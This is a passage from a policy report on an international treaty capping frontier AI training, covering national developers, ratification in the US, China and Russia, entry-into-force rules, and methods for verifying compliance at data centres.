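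The commission might try to turn the five companies into one developer by voting to stop frontier work at the other four. With exactly half of the votes, it could block proposals but would need other shareholders' support to pass its own. American Action Forum worries that government directors on rival boards would have reason to manage the whole industry rather than help each company compete. It notes that federal law already forbids one person from being a director of two competing firms. Some coordination of that kind might be useful for a treaty, but an exclusive licence would achieve it more openly and would also bind companies in which the government held no shares.

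Public shareholding could also make a treaty harder to accept. Sanders's office suggests that the fund could start by paying out 5 per cent of its value each year. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A low ceiling on training would probably reduce the companies' value and therefore everyone's payment. Similarly, Huddleston and DeHaven argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a domestic rule that lowers the value of a company the government partly owns.

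### Nationalizing the laboratories outright

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that frontier AI may never be a good business. Models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese and open competitors give away products that are nearly as good. If investors lose faith in OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders think the government should nationalize the companies before they collapse, rather than just take shares in them.

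Their plan would divide each company in two. Research and product development would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, while the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, perhaps under local ownership. Staff would receive civil-service pay. Congress could then stop rival laboratories from each training similar models, and limit training according to its public costs and benefits.

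Waiting for a company to collapse would make it cheap to buy, but the wait may be long, at least for Anthropic. In June Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualised revenue of nearly $47 billion, although OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The plan would also not produce a single developer, because Schneier and Sanders allow private laboratories to remain. The country could have two public developers and several private ones. They also want public models to be open, which would make it hard to keep dangerous models within a single body.

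The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both full nationalization and government stakes. It argues that competition shows which ideas work, while officials protect the companies they already know. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn helped to abolish the board after concluding that the industry had captured it. The institute also fears that a government with power over AI companies would use that power to control speech.

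Some of these objections would apply in full to the Laboratory, especially the one about innovation, because a sole developer has no domestic competitors. But R Street's claim that nationalization would weaken America against its rivals assumes that those rivals are free to race, so it would be less persuasive if China accepted the same ceiling. R Street also reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. R Street presents this as a warning about political interference, but it also shows that a small stake with the right powers attached can let a government decide what a private company does, and a treaty would need the American government to be able to do that.

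### A voluntary accord and a proposed ban

None of these ownership plans is law. The United States instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its message to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

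Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to internal and external audits. The White House has considered giving the framework legal force. Auditors who already know the companies' systems could be useful to a later treaty, but under the accord several companies would keep building frontier AI, and they made their promises only to the American government.

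Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter law that involves no public ownership. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September, would ban building or deploying AI that outperforms people in most tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That threshold is ten times the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

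People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call "the corporate death penalty". They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. When Congress banned private nuclear weapons in 1946, it also provided for a public body that could build them, but Sanders and Casar propose only a ban. Congress could turn their bill into an exclusive licence by letting the department grant a single charter, though the holder would still be barred from building superintelligence.

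The bill might leave a national developer no frontier work, because it also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in September that current models can do this. If so, the ban would cover existing models. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it.

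The original bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill has little chance in the current Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) notes that the Republican majority has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

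### China's competing companies

China's government could probably create a national developer faster than the US government could, but has shown little interest in doing so. A 2025 law confirms that private firms are an important part of the economy, and several of the leading AI developers are private. DeepSeek grew out of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Moonshot has raised money from private investors, including Alibaba.

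The state steers these companies partly by providing computing power and business they need. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies has pushed those companies to invest in computing power. The current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services, evaluate models, and monitor and direct the use of computing power nationally. A private laboratory that depends on state data centres and state customers has good reason to cooperate, even if the government owns none of its shares.

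The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if an important laboratory resisted guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or a war or acute crisis broke out over Taiwan. An American breakthrough or companies' use of foreign data centres beyond the state's control might have the same effect. Even then, the review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal takeover.

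Merging the companies would differ from the mergers China usually carries out. In 2015 China combined its two main train manufacturers into CRRC, but the state already controlled both. To combine DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's AI division, China would have to buy out or overrule private shareholders, some of them foreign. It would also have to separate Alibaba's researchers from a shopping and cloud business, and decide whose methods the new body would use.

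The government could avoid most of this by choosing one company and forbidding the rest to train above the treaty's lower line. Its 2023 rules on generative AI would not be enough, because they cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and development that stays inside an organisation. China would need a new rule that covers training. It could enforce the rule by controlling the supply of chips and power. The other companies could still sell smaller models.

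### Sber and Yandex

Russia has fewer developers to bring together. The two best known are Sber, the country's largest bank, which makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, an internet company with its own models. The state has held half of Sber plus one share through its National Wealth Fund since 2020. Yandex is privately owned. Its former Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 to a group of Russian investors that included senior managers and a fund belonging to the oil company Lukoil. The Kremlin had already obtained a safeguard in 2019, when Yandex agreed to give a public-interest foundation a special share with the power to block certain sensitive deals.

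Moscow could therefore name Sber as its national developer without nationalizing anything. It would still need a law to keep Yandex and everyone else below the lower line. The treaty would also have to state, as in the liability clause above, that Sber's acts counted as Russia's. If Moscow wanted the skills of both companies, it would have to buy Yandex's AI division or pressure its owners into giving it up, and then separate it from the search engine and other services that use its models. The two companies have tried working together before, launching a joint online shopping business in 2018, but they ended the partnership two years later.

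## Ratification and entry into force

If the American and Chinese presidents signed a treaty that put their national developers under the same ceiling, the ceiling would not yet bind the Laboratory's training runs. Signing such a treaty shows only that a government intends to seek approval at home. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A rushed run above the ceiling might break that rule, but inspectors would not yet have the right to look for one.

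### The Senate

The US Constitution allows the president to make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 are present, that takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since 1967, so an AI treaty would need support from both.

The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations considers it first. The committee can recommend approval or rejection, pass the treaty on without a recommendation, or do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Unlike a bill, which expires at the end of each two-year Congress, a treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate disposes of it or returns it to the president. But if a Congress ends before the full Senate has voted, the committee has to report the treaty again.

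Once the treaty reaches the floor, senators can amend its text, though the other parties would then have to accept the change. Next they debate a resolution of ratification. Passing it gives the Senate's consent, but only the president can ratify the treaty, and may still decide not to.

Senators can attach conditions to the resolution. A reservation changes what the United States is promising, an understanding records how it interprets a phrase, and a declaration usually states policy. Approving the resolution takes a two-thirds vote, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a simple majority can attach a condition. So 51 senators could add a term that China would reject, even if 67 were willing to approve the treaty without it.

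The Senate would probably attach many conditions to the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its first article requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" that other parties take to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. A senator would want to know whether the United States would have to stand aside while China sabotaged a data centre in India. The Senate might add an understanding that the article does not cover the use of force, and China would have to decide whether to accept that reading.

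Three votes on weapons treaties show what can decide ratification. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the convention and had held it up. President Clinton secured a floor vote partly by agreeing to reorganise the foreign policy agencies as Helms wanted. Chemical companies lobbied for the convention because it restricts trade with states that do not join. It was also due to take effect five days after the vote, whether or not the United States joined. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, announced his support on the day of the vote, after Clinton promised in writing to be prepared to withdraw if the convention helped to spread chemical weapons.

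Senators removed a condition that would have delayed American ratification until Russia had ratified, but they kept 28 others. One bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Senate could easily attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, such as one barring inspectors from taking the Laboratory's training code out of the country, and China could then copy it.

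The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. The Foreign Relations Committee had not acted on it for two years. Then Majority Leader Trent Lott offered a vote at about two weeks' notice, and the treaty's supporters accepted before they had the votes. When they realised they would lose, they asked for a delay, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Opponents mainly argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American weapons might become unreliable without testing. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified that they could not yet guarantee that computer simulations would replace tests.

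A national developer would give its managers similar influence. Senators would want to hear from the Laboratory's director before voting to limit its work. If the director testified that the ceiling was dangerous or that China could evade it, that might persuade 34 senators to vote no, which is enough to block ratification.

The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Thirteen Republicans voted for it. President Obama had promised more than $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, and had assured senators that the treaty would not constrain American missile defences. Military leaders and former Republican secretaries of state also supported the treaty. Obama and his allies wanted a vote before January, when a new Congress with more Republicans would meet and the Foreign Relations Committee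 would have had to start again.

Even with the Senate's consent, the United States would need implementing legislation to carry out most of an AI treaty. Only Congress can create new federal crimes and provide money, so the House of Representatives would have to pass the legislation too. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty duty that needs such a law does not bind American courts without one, and that the president cannot make it binding alone. Congress passed the law for the Chemical Weapons Convention eighteen months after the Senate's vote, and the United States declared its chemical plants to the inspectors about three years late. If a similar delay happened with AI, the treaty would bind the United States while private companies could still lawfully train models above the ceiling. It would be safer to pass the law first and have it take effect with the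 treaty.

### Agreements without two thirds of the Senate

Presidents make most American international agreements without the treaty procedure. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, calls these executive agreements. Brookings (2020) divides them into those that Congress authorises, usually before negotiations and less often afterwards, and those that the president makes alone. The State Department generally chooses the form, sometimes after consulting Congress. The choice matters mainly under American law, because every form binds the United States equally under international law.

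| Form | Votes needed if everyone votes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 in the Senate | New START, 2010 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 | SALT I interim agreement on missile launchers, 1972 |
| Agreement by the president alone | None | Paris climate agreement, 2016 |

A congressional-executive agreement needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 to 38, which would have been too few votes for a treaty. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, from the American Society of International Law, says the prevailing view is that presidents may use this form wherever they could use a treaty. Some senators have disputed this for important agreements, and the Senate has repeatedly insisted on the treaty form for significant arms control.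 The practical advantage may also be small, because unless Congress agreed in advance to limit debate, as it does for many trade deals, supporters would usually need 60 senators to end debate, only seven fewer than for a treaty.

Congress could approve an agreement in advance, in the law that created the Laboratory. It might authorise the president to agree with China on any ceiling within a stated range, provided China accepted inspections. This would avoid the risk of creating a Laboratory for a treaty that the Senate later rejected. But Congress would be voting on terms it had not seen, and it might set a range too narrow for the negotiators to use.

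The president's power to act alone is more limited. A 1961 law forbids the president to commit the United States to militarily significant limits on its armaments except by treaty or with authority from Congress. It is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament. In *Presidential Power over International Law*, Hathaway (2009) regards the president as a "necessary but rarely sufficient" actor in making international law.

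An agreement made by the president alone would be more useful if the country had a national developer. If the Laboratory were a federal agency under the president's control, the president could order it to stay below the agreed ceiling without any new law. If American law already kept everyone else below the lower line, that order would bring the United States into compliance. Reaching the same point with five private companies could take years. However, the next president could quickly cancel the order.

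In September 2016, President Obama and President Xi joined the Paris agreement together in Hangzhou. Obama had not asked Congress to approve it. President Trump withdrew the United States, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. China would therefore have good reason to expect that an AI agreement made without congressional approval might last only until the next US election.

Beijing could trust an agreement more if Congress approved it, and most if it were a treaty, because 67 Senate votes would show that many members of both parties accepted the limits. But presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. The implementing law might last longer, since only Congress could repeal it. If that law capped the Laboratory's training runs whether or not the treaty remained in force, a president who left the treaty would still have to persuade Congress to lift the cap.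 Such a cap would give China more lasting protection than the choice between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement. The Senate might reject it, though, because it would still bind the United States if China withdrew.

### Approval in Beijing and Moscow

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. The committee has about 175 members and usually meets every two months. The foreign ministry and the ministry responsible for the subject send the treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet, which submits it to the committee. More than half of all members must vote in favour, and the president of China then ratifies the treaty. An AI treaty would need this procedure if it conflicted with Chinese law or if its text required ratification.

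After the Standing Committee approves a treaty, the Chinese government can still choose when to deposit its ratification, the step that makes China's consent final. The Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. The Test-Ban Treaty has been before China's legislature for many years, and China has not ratified it.

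Russia ratifies treaties by passing a federal law, and its 1995 law on treaties requires this for arms control treaties. The president normally introduces the bill, and at least 226 of the 450 deputies in the State Duma, the lower house, must vote for it. The Federation Council, the upper house, must then consider it before the president signs it. For New START, the two houses voted on successive days in January 2011, about a month after the US Senate.

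The Duma was slower to approve START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Russia and the United States signed in January 1993. The US Senate approved it three years later, but the Duma, where President Yeltsin's opponents were strong, delayed it until April 2000. By then elections had produced a friendlier Duma, and Vladimir Putin had just won the presidency. The Duma also approved the Test-Ban Treaty that month. START II never took effect, because Russia had made it conditional on missile defence agreements that the US Senate did not approve.

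When a legislature can refuse, its approval shows that people outside the government also accept the treaty. A vote by today's Duma or the Standing Committee is much weaker evidence of this, because the leadership has normally decided beforehand. American negotiators would learn more from whether Xi Jinping had personally and publicly endorsed the ceiling than from the size of the majority.

The vote still has legal uses. In Russia a ratified treaty prevails over an ordinary law that conflicts with it, so Sber could not cite such a law to justify exceeding the ceiling. The status of treaties in Chinese law is less certain, and China often passes domestic rules to implement them. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. If China published a rule limiting training and began to enforce it against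 Alibaba or DeepSeek before ratifying, that would be better evidence of intent than a unanimous vote.

### Forty-four states, or two

States must also agree on how many ratifications will bring the treaty into force. The negotiators of the Test-Ban Treaty listed 44 states that had taken part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. All 44 must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. The negotiators wanted to prevent some states with nuclear technology from testing weapons while others could not. India objected to being on the list and said it would not sign.

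The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, although nearly 180 states have ratified it. It requires ratification by 44 specific states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

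A simple calculation shows how demanding the rule is. Suppose that each of the 44 states has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying and that the chances are independent. The probability that all of them ratify is

0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 0.41.

A treaty that needed only the United States and China would also have about a 41 per cent chance of entering into force if each country had a 64 per cent chance of ratifying it (0.64² ≈ 0.41). The percentages are invented, and the two decisions would not be independent, because each country would be watching the other. One country's approval could encourage the other to ratify, or each could wait for the other to go first.

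New START took effect when the United States and Russia exchanged their ratifications in Munich on 5 February 2011, so neither was bound before the other. An AI treaty between the United States and China could use the same method, but Russia and any American ally with enough chips would still be free to exceed the ceiling.

Some agreements use a weighted rule instead. INTELSAT's required ratification by a set number of members holding a set share of the investment. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by 55 states, including enough industrialised states to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A rule based on computing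 power could give a government the same bargaining position.

For parallel national developers, it seems best to require only the United States and China to ratify the treaty before it takes effect at first, and to set a fixed date by which they would review whether Russia and others had joined. If many states had to ratify first, any one of them could block limits on the two countries that most need them.

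### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments can be slow to act even on a much milder agreement, as the progress of the Council of Europe's convention on AI shows. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and requires governments to ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

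After Albania signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's record in its Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed the same totals in October.

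The convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from members. Fifteen member states have signed, none of them EU countries. Once these conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the remaining four ratified in December 2026, it would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

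The EU took twenty months to ratify the convention, although it already had an AI law that covers much of the same ground. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The member governments adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* in April, and ratification followed. The United States signed on the opening day, under President Joe Biden, but R Street noted at the time that the administration had given no date for sending the convention to the Senate. More than two years later, it has not ratified the convention.

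The convention would not cover the Laboratory's training runs even if every signatory ratified it. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a new frontier model would normally fall under that exclusion. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, who thinks the security exemption weakens the convention. That may be a fair criticism given the convention's own purposes, but the same exemption would make an arms control treaty nearly worthless.

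China and Russia are also outside the convention. The Council of Europe (2025) lists the non-member states that helped to draft it, and neither is among them. Under the rules published with that list, other states can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite them. Ukraine signed in May 2025 and, once it ratifies, could therefore keep Russia out. A treaty meant to restrain rivals could not give each member a veto over who joins.

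### The cost of waiting

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for such limits may be START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, because of its technical detail and inspections. START entered into force more than three years after it was signed. The Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, ceased to exist within five months of signing, and three of the new states with Soviet weapons on their territory had to join the treaty and promise to give up those weapons.

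Delays like this would weaken a fixed ceiling on training compute, because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then t years after the treaty opens for signature, a training run at the ceiling would achieve what originally needed 3ᵗ times as much compute.

| Agreement | From opening for signature to entry into force | How much further a fixed AI ceiling would reach after the same delay |
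|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | 6½ months | 1.8 times |
| New START | 10 months | 2.5 times |
| START | 3 years 4 months | 40 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | 110 times |

The ceiling would still achieve much of what its negotiators intended if ratification took about as long as New START's, but the negotiators would probably need to write a new treaty if it took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

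States can apply a treaty provisionally, following some or all of its rules before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it promised to apply the rules at once, and inspectors were in Damascus about two weeks before the convention bound it. The Test-Ban Treaty's organisation has also built most of its worldwide monitoring network and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

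An American president could apply an AI treaty provisionally only as far as existing law allowed. If the Laboratory were a federal agency, it could notify China of its training runs and stay below the ceiling from the day of signing. Letting Chinese inspectors search private data centres would probably have to wait for Congress. Some senators might also oppose the treaty out of resentment that its limits began before they had voted.

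Many arms control treaties phase in their obligations after entering into force. New START gave both countries seven years to reach its limits, but inspections began within about two months. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to declare their stocks within 30 days and destroy them within ten years. The United States finished in 2023, after both the original deadline and an extended one had passed. States can move slowly on weapons because they can destroy an extra missile later. It would be harder to reverse the training of a model just before the ceiling took effect, since copies might survive and its developers would remember how they made it. It would therefore be better for an AI treaty to freeze the size of training runs on the day of signing and phase in inspections afterwards. To discourage a rush to train larger models, each party could also agree to surrender or delete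 any model it trained above the ceiling between signing and entry into force.

Negotiators could deal with the remaining delay by agreeing on a formula for the ceiling instead of a fixed number. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP at signing and fell threefold each year, it would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a ten-month wait, and a run at the ceiling would produce roughly the same capability as before. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the formula would tighten the limit more than intended. A technical body could correct the rate, but the Senate might then insist on approving each correction, which would take 67 votes.

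## Checking compliance

If the United States and China ratified a treaty, each would have to check the other's declared facilities and look for undeclared development. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at a declared data centre have to establish that the reported work happened, that the rules allowed it, and that the chips did nothing else. Every part of the scheme has to be reliable, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever check was easiest to fool.

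### Counting chips and accounting for their time

Inspectors would start with an inventory of AI chips. In the simplest scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), each country reports where its chips are, and inspectors check a random sample against the report. Cameras and guarded gates then make it hard to move chips out unnoticed. Arms control has used similar monitoring. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

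Counting chips is difficult because inspectors can be shown fake servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses a case in which US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers with the right labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them around. A stronger test is to make a running chip identify itself with a secret key stored inside it.

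An inventory shows how many chips a site has but not how they were used. Inspectors can check this through compute accounting. They multiply the number of chips by the time available, then subtract the chip time used for work they have confirmed as permitted. The remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about two fifths of an H100's top speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would then take

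10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days,

or 29 days on 1,000 chips. A declared site with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month, and 29,000 is about 1 per cent of that. Inspectors who could account for only 99 per cent of the site's work could not rule out a forbidden run.

With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a run that exceeded it would need 29 million chip-days, or the whole site for almost ten months, and inspectors could hardly miss that. A ceiling high enough to leave the Laboratory useful work would therefore also be much easier to check there. The lower limit would be harder to check, because every commercial data centre in the country would have to stay under it. Inspectors might need their most precise accounting at sites that do no secret work.

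### Checking samples of the reported work

Compute accounting depends on the developer's reports being true. Inspectors can test them by repeating some of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors pick some of the intervals, rerun the training for those intervals on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the saved copies.

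They would not have to repeat very much. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false and inspectors picked 300 at random, their chance of picking at least one false interval would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record, which nobody can yet guarantee. Baker and colleagues list better tests for faked code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is also awkward to check by re-running because the same request can give slightly different results each time.

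Scher and Thiergart suggest another method, which doesn't require inspectors to see any code. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Training a large model means constantly passing large updates among thousands of chips, which the slow connections would prevent. Answering questions in text could continue because it needs far less traffic. Inspectors could check the cabling by eye and leave cameras to watch it. The slow connections might disrupt services that use images or video, and new training methods might need less traffic. Still, Scher and Thiergart think this could be one of the most effective methods if states needed an agreement soon. It would suit commercial data centres particularly well, since US law would already bar them from large training runs.

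The Laboratory itself has to train large models, so its inspectors would need re-runs or something similar. But its code, data and finished models are exactly what a rival would most like to steal. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford, propose a neutral data centre that the states would build, inspect and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

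1. As the Laboratory's chips work, a security feature or separate device produces a short code, like a fingerprint, for each piece of data. The code does not reveal the data.
2. Inspectors receive the codes and choose which work to check.
3. The Laboratory sends that work, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
4. The neutral data centre confirms that the work matches its code, which shows that nobody has altered it since. It then runs the tests and releases only the result, such as "pass" or "fail".

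The newest AI chips can already produce such codes, though perhaps not securely enough to resist a determined government. The alternative is to put devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version of this, but it deals only with known clusters and does not cover how to find hidden ones.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

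Some things are easier for inspectors to check if they work on site, such as whether researchers have started using an unreported method. Two American companies began a small trial of resident inspection in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who received company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

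The new access at Anthropic made a clear difference. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written without it and relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. About two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

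In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public saw little of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was not free to discuss.

In September, before the access began, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one, because it had too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave. A treaty would address much of this, since inspectors would have a legal right to enter, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to have close social ties to the Laboratory.

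However, a treaty would make confidentiality much harder. Anthropic let METR see secrets that it withheld from competitors, whereas the Laboratory's inspectors would be its competitors. The Laboratory would probably let them see much less and send many of their questions to the neutral data centre. METR's practice of stating what it cannot discuss would be worth copying, because an inspector could then tell both governments, without revealing any secrets, that the Laboratory had refused to answer a particular question.

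### What is ready, and what would take years

The three main studies, from 2024 and 2025, seem to disagree about how soon compliance could be verified. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart think verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", although most of their methods need years of research first.

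The two papers differ mainly over access. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors inside data centres to make up for much of the missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. Harack and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for a Laboratory that supplied the armed forces.

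Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, any of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, and could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three use features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get round all three of these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

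| Method | Time needed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Inspectors counting and identifying chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Joint monitoring of gates and fences | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Sealed box with a monitoring processor beside each chip | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about a year to make and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
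| AI chips with strong monitoring built in | 3 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices outside the chips, such as on network cables | Perhaps only months for some devices, with further research needed for use at scale | Harack and colleagues |
| Full checks on data-centre computing | A few years, five at the cautious end | Harack and colleagues |

Most of these timelines start when governments begin funding the work, some of which is already under way. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic location check has worked on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes physical inspection as the most straightforward method, but one that takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor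 a site continuously. The US agency that enforces chip export controls already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology.

A treaty that took effect in 2027 would therefore need more inspectors in more places than one that took effect in 2032. Governments would have to accept the most intrusive inspections at the start, when they trusted each other least. If inspectors could not resolve a doubt about some chips, the parties could switch those chips off and check that they stayed off. That would work today, but the owner would lose any services the chips provided.

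### Finding chips that nobody declared

During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but failed to detect the country's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the fact that the agency relied heavily on checks at particular facilities. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

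AI proposals may have a similar weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

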